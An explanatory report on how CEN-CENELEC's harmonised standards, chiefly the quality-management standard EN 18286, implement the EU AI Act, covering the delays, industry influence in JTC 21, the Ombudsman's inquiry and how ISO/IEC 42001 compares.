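# Technical standards as a route for spreading the EU AI Act's rules beyond Europe

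## What are harmonised standards, and how does the AI Act use them?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its main product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools, safety components in machinery and systems that recognise people by their faces. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act sets out what a provider must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A technical standard is a published, voluntary document that sets requirements or methods agreed by the members of a standards body. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are responsible for the standards that support the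 high-risk rules. They published their first standard for the Act, EN 18286, in July 2026.

It is unclear whether such standards also spread EU rules to companies and countries outside the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules abroad through market forces the "Brussels effect". The effect is de facto when companies choose to follow EU rules elsewhere, often because one way of working for all customers costs less than two. It is de jure when other governments adopt similar laws. Bradford expects the effect only under certain conditions, including a large EU market. *Standardisation of the AI Act*, a European Commission policy page, says the standards will "position the EU to set global benchmarks for trustworthy AI". How plausible that is depends first on what legal effect a harmonised standard has, and for whom.

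### Requirements in the law, detail in the standard

In its first decades, the European Community tried to settle the technical details of products in legislation. Governments had to agree unanimously on matters as small as tractors' rear-view mirrors, and progress was slow. In 1985, ministers adopted the New Approach. Legislation would state only the essential requirements (the results a product must attain or the hazards its maker must deal with), and European standards would supply the technical means. The European Parliament and the Council renewed this method in Decision 768/2008/EC. In the recitals, they asked for essential requirements precise enough "to create legally binding obligations" and presented the legal advantage of following a harmonised standard as a way to encourage its use.

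The accuracy requirement is an example of how the AI Act divides work between the law and the standards. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy but gives no figure. For software that ranks job applicants, somebody has to decide what a correct ranking is, how to measure it and how many errors are too many. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards under which providers select, declare and validate their accuracy metrics. In its request, it defined accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task the provider designed it for, and said that statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of this.

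### From request to presumption

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body adopts to support an EU law, in response to a formal standardisation request from the Commission. The current request for AI, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), replaced one made in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The new request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking a system against the law before it goes on the market). The Commission set a deadline of 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the decision, although the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had already reported significant delays. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

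JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. Experts join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission says its officials attend as counsellors and observers but do not draft. The Commission still has some influence over the text because its request prescribes part of the form. Each harmonised standard must contain an annex that matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act and identifies relevant requirements the standard does not cover. If a definition in the standard differs from the Act's, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails.

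A finished draft then goes to public enquiry, in which the national bodies collect comments and vote. The enquiry for EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, and the approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Some later standards may skip this second vote if the enquiry vote is positive, under exceptional measures from October 2025 that Longterm Wiki summarises. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists EN 18286 as adopted on 12 July 2026. CEN's members must adopt each European standard, unaltered, as a national standard. Seven of its 34 member countries are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, so EN 18286 should become a national standard there too. In the United Kingdom and Türkiye, however, it is a voluntary standard without the AI Act behind it.

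Publication by CEN and CENELEC gives a standard no legal effect under the Act, even inside the EU. The Commission must first assess whether the standard meets the request and satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. If it does, the Commission must publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation. Member states can object to a standard they find inadequate. For EN 18286, about three months passed between publication and citation. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) still listed citation as expected "later in 2026". The Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable.

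Citation creates a presumption of conformity. Under the first paragraph of the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), high-risk systems that conform to cited harmonised standards, or to parts of them, "shall be presumed to be in conformity" with the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The presumption moves the burden of proof, so a public authority that doubts a system's conformity can still challenge it but has to disprove it. If a standard does not cover a requirement, the provider is in the same position on that requirement as if the standard did not exist. The European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist*, which sets out what officials verify before citation, likewise limits the presumption to requirements that the standard "actually"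 covers.

### Why a voluntary standard binds in practice

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, but those who do not must show compliance another way, which means more paperwork and less certainty. If a provider has applied no harmonised standards, Annex IV of the Act requires its technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions it adopted instead. The authority may then dispute whether those solutions are sufficient. In *Public.Resource.Org*, decided on 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law because of their legal effects, even though they are voluntary, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

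The pressure is stronger for biometric systems. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards in full may either check its own compliance or use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. It must use a notified body if it has applied the standards only in part or not at all, or if neither harmonised standards nor a substitute from the Commission exists. Providers of biometric systems therefore cannot assess their own compliance until the Commission has cited standards for the remaining requirements. The notified body also examines the provider's quality management system against Article 17, under the procedure in Annex VII of the Act.

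The substitute is a set of common specifications, technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. Article 41, as passed in 2024, allows this only if the Commission has already requested a harmonised standard and one of four things has gone wrong: no standards body accepted the request, the standards missed the deadline, they do not sufficiently address fundamental rights, or they do not comply with the request. There must also be no cited standard covering the requirements, and none expected within a reasonable period. The August 2025 deadline is long past, so lateness is easy to establish, but the Commission has more room to judge what counts as a "reasonable period". Common specifications also confer a presumption of conformity, but a provider who does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so providers have less freedom to depart from them than from a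 standard.

### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 specifies a quality management system, meaning the written policies, procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to make sure its products meet requirements. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have one. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard's publication, says "This standard changes everything", but the standard's legal reach is more modest than that.

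CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard that went to public enquiry, indicates the intended coverage. Its Annex ZA, which links the standard's clauses to the law, matched the draft to all thirteen points of Article 17(1), from the strategy for regulatory compliance to the staff responsible for it. The point on risk management was covered only if the provider also had a risk management system that complies with Article 9. The annex marked Article 17(2), which adjusts these duties to the provider's size, as "Not covered". It covered only the first sentence of Article 11, which requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It did not cover the rules on what the documentation must contain, although the Commission had asked for full coverage of Article 11, mainly through the quality management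 standard. The published standard's annex may differ, and only that version counts for the presumption of conformity.

Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. Article 11, on technical documentation, is in Section 2, but Article 17, on quality management systems, is in Section 3, among the general obligations of providers. Read literally, the Act gives a provider who follows EN 18286 a presumption of conformity for technical documentation but not for the quality management system, which is the standard's whole subject. The enquiry draft has the same mismatch, since JTC 21 defined "essential requirement" by reference to Section 2 but listed Article 17 under that heading in Annex ZA.

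The Commission asked for a standard on Article 17 and cited the result, so it evidently regards the coverage as proper. The EU's general regulation on standardisation gives this some support, because it lets the Commission cite a standard that satisfies requirements in the relevant legislation and does not limit those requirements to one section. But the presumption of conformity comes from the AI Act, and the general regulation only determines when the Commission may cite a standard. This gap may matter little, since an authority would find it awkward to fault a provider for following a document that the Commission had found adequate, but no dispute has tested it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December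 2027 and August 2028.

Suppose a company in Toronto sells software that ranks job applicants to employers in Germany. The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, so it applies to this company (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company adopts EN 18286, which JTC 21 described in draft as tailored both to providers inside the EU and to those outside it that sell there or intend to. Under the standard, the company assigns responsibilities, sets up procedures for design, testing and data management, controls its suppliers, and prepares to monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents.

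By following the standard, the company gains a recognised way to meet Article 17, which carries the presumption of conformity if the Commission's reading is right. It doesn't gain an exemption from outside assessment, because Article 43(2) already lets providers of hiring software check their own compliance. That self-check includes verifying the quality management system, and with the standard the company doesn't have to devise its own interpretation of Article 17 for that step.

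EN 18286 requires the company to have a procedure for testing its software, but following that procedure does not establish that the rankings are accurate, that the training data are free of unlawful bias or that a recruiter can effectively overrule the system. Articles 10, 14 and 15 cover those matters. Adopting the standard also does not establish how the company treats applicants in Canada. In the draft, JTC 21 allowed a provider to set boundaries to its quality management system, for example geographic ones, so the company could apply EN 18286 only for its German customers. If it chose to extend the same procedures to its Canadian customers, that would be a small case of the de facto Brussels effect, though the AI Act would not have required it to do so.

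### The other standards, and the models they leave out

EN 18286 is meant to work with a set of related standards on the AI system itself. The table shows the status of these standards in July 2026, as given in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The article numbers come from the enquiry draft and the standardisation request.

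| Subject | Standard | Articles of the Act | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17, part of 11 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 in the 2025 numbering | 15 | Draft, October 2025; not in the July 2026 sheet |
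| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | Draft, July 2026 |

The numbering of the 18229 series is unsettled. In October 2025, JTC 21 planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 and accuracy and robustness in part 2. By July 2026, the Luxembourg sheet listed separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, with transparency as part 2. It listed no part on accuracy and robustness among the major standards.

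All of these concern high-risk systems, the only subject of the current request. The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) includes OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini in this class. Article 40(1) also allows harmonised standards for these models, but the Commission has so far relied on a voluntary code of practice. It has endorsed the code as a means of complying, and its AI Office has been enforcing the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. Signing the code gives no presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as "unique to harmonised standards". If EU rules are shaping how the largest AI developers build their general-purpose models, in Europe or elsewhere, they are not yet doing so through JTC 21's standards. Those standards affect these companies only where they also provide a high-risk system, or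 where a customer who builds one asks them for evidence.

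## Why were the standards late, and who decides what they say?

EN 18286 came out more than fourteen months after the Commission's first deadline for the whole set of standards, when most of the others were still drafts. The Commission had set that deadline, 30 April 2025, in its first request of 22 May 2023. By January 2025 it was preparing a replacement request, which it announced in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025). The final version, adopted in June, set the August 2025 deadline, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

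In February 2025, with less than three months left before the first deadline, about a dozen officials from the European Commission and its in-house research service reviewed every draft. They used a checklist that outside consultants normally apply. The wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, the tests must be reproducible, and the requirements must concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. The Commission later listed the main problems as the "level of granularity of technical requirements", how the standards interact, and their structure and scope. It gave no examples, but judging by the checklist, an instruction to test hiring software "adequately" for bias would probably not be detailed enough, because two competent testers could follow it and reach opposite verdicts.

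The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met from 14 to 16 October 2025 and set a new target of the last quarter of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the formal vote on a standard if the national bodies had approved it at public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary in its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*.

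*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps could undermine consensus and seriously harm standardisation. Their warning has some force because, if JTC 21 skips the formal vote, it leaves comments from the enquiry to the next version of the standard. If a trade union made a sound objection to a test for bias, companies could still rely on the unamended test until the revision, provided the Commission cited the standard. EN 18286 did go through a formal vote.

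In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed the Act's high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. Recital 2 of the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) says that late standards and late preparations by national authorities had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The regulation moved the rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first of these rules would have applied.

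### What took the time

Nobody has published a breakdown of the delay, but the dates of EN 18286 allow a rough one. The public enquiry began 29 months after the first request, and the enquiry and approval vote together took less than eight months. Formal voting therefore explains only a small part of the delay. But the working groups also need consensus while they draft, and disagreements at that stage can add months that can't be identified from these dates.

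Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards for *Bias baked in* (2025). The group reports that a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for an organisation's AI management system, delayed the start of work on quality management by over a year. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the international standard for this purpose. Other experts thought it was too far from European requirements. They eventually agreed to go through it line by line and diverge where they needed to.

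Some interviewees suspected large companies of deliberately causing such delays to keep the work at the international level. The group offers no evidence beyond the suspicion, and it is hard for outsiders to tell deliberate delay from ordinary disagreement over a text.

The subject was also new. Harmonised standards had previously dealt with health and safety, and Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, observed that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Engineers can agree on a flammability test for a toy and the mark it must reach to pass. They can also agree on how to measure the difference in hiring software's rejection rates between men and women, but they cannot determine by measurement how large a difference the law should tolerate. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, acknowledged that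 standards bodies tend to specify a process rather than an outcome, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. Specifying a process lets a committee avoid a question it has no authority to answer, and may explain some of the vagueness that the Commission's officials found. CMS reported that consensus was especially hard to reach on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, as one would expect if rights were the difficulty.

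The Commission made the task harder by requesting the standards early. For the first year, experts were writing them for a bill that legislators were still amending, and the Commission issued the request that matched the final Act only after the first deadline had passed.

A shortage of experts probably mattered too, although there is little evidence for it. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote anything. But in October 2025, the technical boards gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, so they apparently did not think more people would help. Disagreement over content seems to explain the delay better, and if so, skipping the formal vote will save a few months at most.

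### Who drafts and who votes

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, and their members speak for themselves and their employers. Only the national delegations vote. Each national standards body consults its own members in a "mirror committee" on AI, which agrees a position that the head of the delegation must present even if he or she disagrees with it. Four other organisations have a right under EU law to take part, but cannot vote: Small Business Standards, the consumer association ANEC, the environmental coalition ECOS and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

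To join JTC 21, a company pays a membership fee to a national body and asks for a place in its delegation. A company with offices in Ireland, France and Germany can do this in all three countries. Its employees then help form three national positions, and all of them can attend the same working group. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries but the same company defending each other's comments. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of seeing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Consultants' interests are even harder to identify, because they do not have to declare publicly whom they represent.

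The Commission had excluded ETSI, the third European standards organisation, from its request, reportedly because it thought US and Chinese companies had become dominant there. Those companies could still gain access to JTC 21 through the national bodies.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, added others identified as members by colleagues or on conference pages, and counted 143 in all. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, which together made up 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for US ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

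The group acknowledges that the list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every claim. The Commission said there were more than 200 registered experts. People who mention the committee on LinkedIn may also differ from those who don't, since consultants can win clients that way and civil servants have less to gain. The group saw no reason to assume such a bias but offered no check for one.

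In January 2025, the European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But in February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that questionnaire results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched the questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The Commission gave neither the number of replies nor the response rate. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's online platform, which requires a personal login.

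The two counts differ less than they appear to. Corporate Europe Observatory's figures leave 29 people outside industry, consultancy, academia and civil society. If none of them worked for industry, 65 of the 143, or 45 per cent, would fall into the questionnaire's non-industry groups. If seven of the 24 consultants had also described themselves as independents, the share would have passed half. Differences in who replied to the questionnaire could have affected the share as much.

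The Commission's earlier statement is no more reliable. The Commission later explained that the list of members shows only which national body appointed each expert, so officials could not have used it to count members by employer. On this evidence, industry may hold slightly more or slightly less than half of the seats. A public list of the members' employers would quickly settle the question.

### From seats to influence

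The national committees are a better place to look for influence, because they decide how the delegations vote and some publish their membership. From those lists, Corporate Europe Observatory put the corporate share at 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025). Civil society had two of the UK committee's 89 members. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. They had to follow the agreed national position, but they had a say in forming it.

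Whoever writes the first text also has an advantage. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001 for the international committee and then served as JTC 21's editor on quality management. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it as the starting point for the draft.

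Yet in the best-documented dispute over a draft, the large companies did not get what they wanted. JTC 21 did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and it did not use the international definition of risk, which, according to the expert who sat on both committees, would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a positive difference in the working groups, but the group does not trace any change in a draft to them. The Commission's role is clearer. It stated in writing that ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as a matter for the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. Its seven observers in JTC 21 can also warn the drafters about problems that would prevent citation, and the drafters have good reason to listen if they want their standard cited.

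The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into tests takes people who know how to build and test AI systems, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The convenor has real influence because it judges when the group has reached consensus. But small firms also have to comply with the standards, so the appointment does more to balance large companies against small ones than to balance industry against the people AI systems affect.

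Groups that represent those people have much smaller budgets than the technology companies. The EU gives ANEC an average of about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 for all their work on standards, not only AI.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and secure a better balance of interests. Anjinho opened case 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September.

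The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In one of them, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute between two Irish companies over building material, the Court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law. It also held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, reminded the Commission of this duty in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Officials had told the campaigners that the Commission was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it, which she found difficult to reconcile with the case law. In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process and assess the result, but maintained that the standards bodies were responsible for technical content.

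In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission argued that this interest begins when a standard is cited, because until then a draft has no legal effect and is not part of EU law. It also argued that disclosing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this view, the Commission has had to disclose EN 18286 on request since October 2026, but can still refuse to release minutes of the meetings that shaped it. Anjinho replied in April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

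The Commission's reading fits the Court's reasoning, which rested on the legal effects of a standard. Its practical weakness is that, before citation, outsiders can comment on a draft during the public enquiry but cannot see who argued for a clause or what the alternatives were. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group helps to issue, refers readers to their national standards body for details because all ongoing projects are confidential.

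Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit.

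A binding duty to name experts' employers would probably have to come from legislation. The 2012 regulation on standardisation requires the standards bodies to publish a work programme and report to the Commission each year on who takes part, but the Commission has not read it as requiring them to name employers. By early October 2026, the Commission had proposed a new regulation to replace it. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a Brussels group that promotes open technologies. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and JTC 21 will continue under the 2012 rules until a new regulation applies.

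## Can a company use ISO/IEC 42001 to comply with the AI Act?

A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 to prepare for the AI Act, but a certificate gives it no presumption of conformity because the Commission has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. The Commission has also concluded that the standard is unsuitable for Article 17, the Act's provision on quality management. A provider may still offer ISO/IEC 42001 as part of its evidence. Adam Leon Smith, whom JTC 21 listed in August 2024 as editor of its quality management standard, notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that providers may use any standard they choose, including national and sector-specific ones. But the provider would have to show how its procedures meet each point of Article 17, and the authority would know that the Commission had found the standard unsuitable.

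### What a certificate attests

SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. It requires an organisation's top management to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI work, decide how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. At planned intervals, it must audit itself, report the results to management and correct any problems.

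An annex lists 38 controls, specific measures such as recording where training data came from. A company compares its own measures with this list and may leave out a control if it documents the reason. Two companies can therefore hold the same certificate and have quite different safeguards.

Certification is voluntary. Auditors from an outside body examine the organisation's documents and practice, and a certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025 according to Portail Qualité, sets requirements for these bodies. The auditors attest that the management system meets the standard within a stated scope, but they do not test whether, for example, hiring software ranks people correctly. The scope may also be narrow. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls the standard's concept of an organisation "quite flexible" in its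 answer on whether a company can certify a single department. A German employer that sees a certificate on a supplier's website should check that it covers the team that builds the product.

### Two meanings of risk

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in the concept of risk and the overall objective of the management system. Its AI Office had already indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act's final text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

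ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The effect may be good or bad, and the organisation judges it against its own objectives. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity ...", and Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A chance of unexpectedly high sales is therefore a risk under the standard but not under the Act.

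Suppose the Toronto company earns €2 million a year from selling hiring software to German employers. It finds that the software rejects 300 of every 1,000 qualified women and 200 of every 1,000 equally qualified men. It expects complaints about this difference to cost €50,000 a year.

The bias is a minor risk when measured against a revenue objective. The company can't leave the women out of its analysis, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to carry out an impact assessment and consider the results when it assesses risk. It must also commit to meeting applicable legal requirements, including discrimination law. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. If it records the bias, weighs it against revenue and documents why it accepts it, an auditor could find that the management system conforms to the standard. Another company whose policy put equal treatment first would withdraw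 the same software under the same standard. Nobody could tell from the certificate alone which criteria a company had applied.

Under the Act, the company has to estimate how likely the software is to harm applicants' right to equal treatment, and how severely, without counting the €2 million or the €50,000. Here, 100 more of every 1,000 qualified women lose a chance of work than would at the men's rate. The company must eliminate or reduce that risk through design as far as is technically feasible, and Article 10 separately requires it to examine its data for bias. The Act doesn't give a figure for an acceptable gap either, so the company still has to make a judgement, but it must justify that judgement by the effect on applicants, and an authority can reject it.

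### How EN 18286 differs

JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 to do what the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 could not. In the enquiry draft that CEN published, "quality" means compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. The EN 18286 column below follows that draft, so details may differ in the published standard.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems, with requirements tailored to the EU market |
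| Object | How the organisation governs its AI work | Whether the provider and its systems comply with the Act |
| Choice of measures | The organisation may leave out listed controls if it gives reasons | No free choice from a list of controls |
| Link to legal articles | None | An annex matches clauses to Article 17 and part of Article 11 |
| Duties after sale | Controls on monitoring systems and telling users about incidents, which the organisation may exclude with reasons | Post-market monitoring, and reporting of serious incidents to authorities |

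The choice of measures differs because of the rules for harmonised standards. Smith explains that JTC 21 could not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from the ISO/IEC 42001 list. ISO/IEC 42001 is flexible enough for a bank, a hospital and a software firm to use, but that flexibility would make it hard for an authority to say what a provider had to do.

BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), an announcement by the UK's national standards body, says that EN 18286 "aligns with" ISO/IEC 42001. This does not mean that a company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers most of the new standard. An annex in the draft of EN 18286 maps the two standards' clauses to each other, but it only shows where they deal with the same subject. Both have clauses on risk, for instance, but a company could satisfy one without satisfying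 the other.

### What a certified company can reuse

A certified company can keep much of its administrative structure. Its policy, division of responsibilities, training records, document control, supplier checks, internal audits and management reviews can all be carried over to EN 18286, though their content has to change where the Act requires something specific. JTC 21 included notes in the draft for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, also describes some of the international standard's technical and organisational clauses as worth reusing.

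The impact assessment is useful too. If the Toronto company has already measured how its software treats women and men, it can use those results in the risk management that Article 9 requires, but it can't carry over its criteria for accepting the risk.

The company must then add what only the Act requires. It needs a written strategy for regulatory compliance, including how it will assess each system's conformity and handle later changes. It also needs procedures for post-market monitoring, reporting serious incidents and dealing with authorities. If its certificate covers only one department, it must extend the management system to everyone whose work affects the high-risk product. Much of this work must be done separately for each product, so a company with one high-risk system may need to add fairly little to its existing arrangements, while a company with twenty will need to add a lot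 more.

### How international text enters European standards

European standards bodies usually build on existing international work. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, in operation since 1991, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC let the European and international bodies share drafts, develop a text in parallel and vote on it at both levels. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, says that European standardisation relies "preferably" on international standards, and turns to new standards where the international ones do not match the Act.

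The simplest method is identical adoption. CEN and CENELEC take over the international text unchanged and put "EN" in front of its number, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001. By August 2024, JTC 21 had approved the project over a Belgian "no" vote but was unsure whether it still needed to adopt the standard, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). JTC 21 sent the text to enquiry in November 2025, and the Estonian standards body EVS (2026) lists EN ISO/IEC 42001 as valid from 1 April 2026.

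The new prefix did not change the standard's requirements or give it legal effect. In its catalogue entry, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), BSI tells customers who already own the 2023 edition that they can ask for a refund if they bought the new one by mistake. EVS lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". A company can now buy two European standards on managing AI with "EN" in their names, but only EN 18286 is cited under the Act.

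JTC 21 can also build a European standard on international work. For logging, which Article 12 requires, SC 42 has led work on ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard on how AI systems record events. JTC 21 is writing prEN 18229-1 to connect that technical material to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, considers these two drafts among the clearest examples of a deliberate division of labour, in which international bodies write the technical specifications and European bodies link them to EU law.

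An international standard can gain legal effect if a cited harmonised standard requires providers to follow it. As Smith explains, it then becomes part of the route to the presumption of conformity. JTC 21 deliberately avoided such binding references in the EN 18286 draft, so a company gains no legal advantage from ISO/IEC 42001 through that draft.

### Where JTC 21 wrote its own text

*Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards under consideration partly covered the Act's requirements. JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. In 2024, the JRC wrote that existing international work tended to protect "the objectives of organisations using AI", whereas the Act protects individuals. It also pointed out that documents containing only guidance can't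 support a presumption of conformity.

JTC 21 has often adopted an international text and also drafted its own on the same subject. It adopted ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, but it is also drafting prEN 18228 because the Act needs binding requirements aimed at harm to people. ETUC reported that by September 2024 JTC 21 had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC, citing the "specificities of the European context". On bias, it adopted the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 12791 and is drafting prEN 18283. On data, it adopted ISO/IEC 8183, which describes the data life cycle, and is drafting prEN 18284. The JRC had found that international work on data did not tie a provider's measures closely enough to the risks its system posed. For basic vocabulary, JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 22989.

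By July 2026 the European committee, JTC 21, had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité. The international committee, SC 42, had published 44 and was working on 48. JTC 21 draws on a larger body of international work, but it is writing the main requirements for high-risk systems itself.

### Is the EU free to go its own way?

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers goods, limits members' freedom to depart from international standards. Article 2.4 requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations unless those standards would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means of achieving a legitimate aim. That rule concerns mandatory requirements, such as those in the AI Act. EN 18286 is voluntary, so the agreement's code of practice for standards bodies fits it better.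 The code contains a similar duty but allows departures for reasons that include "an insufficient level of protection".

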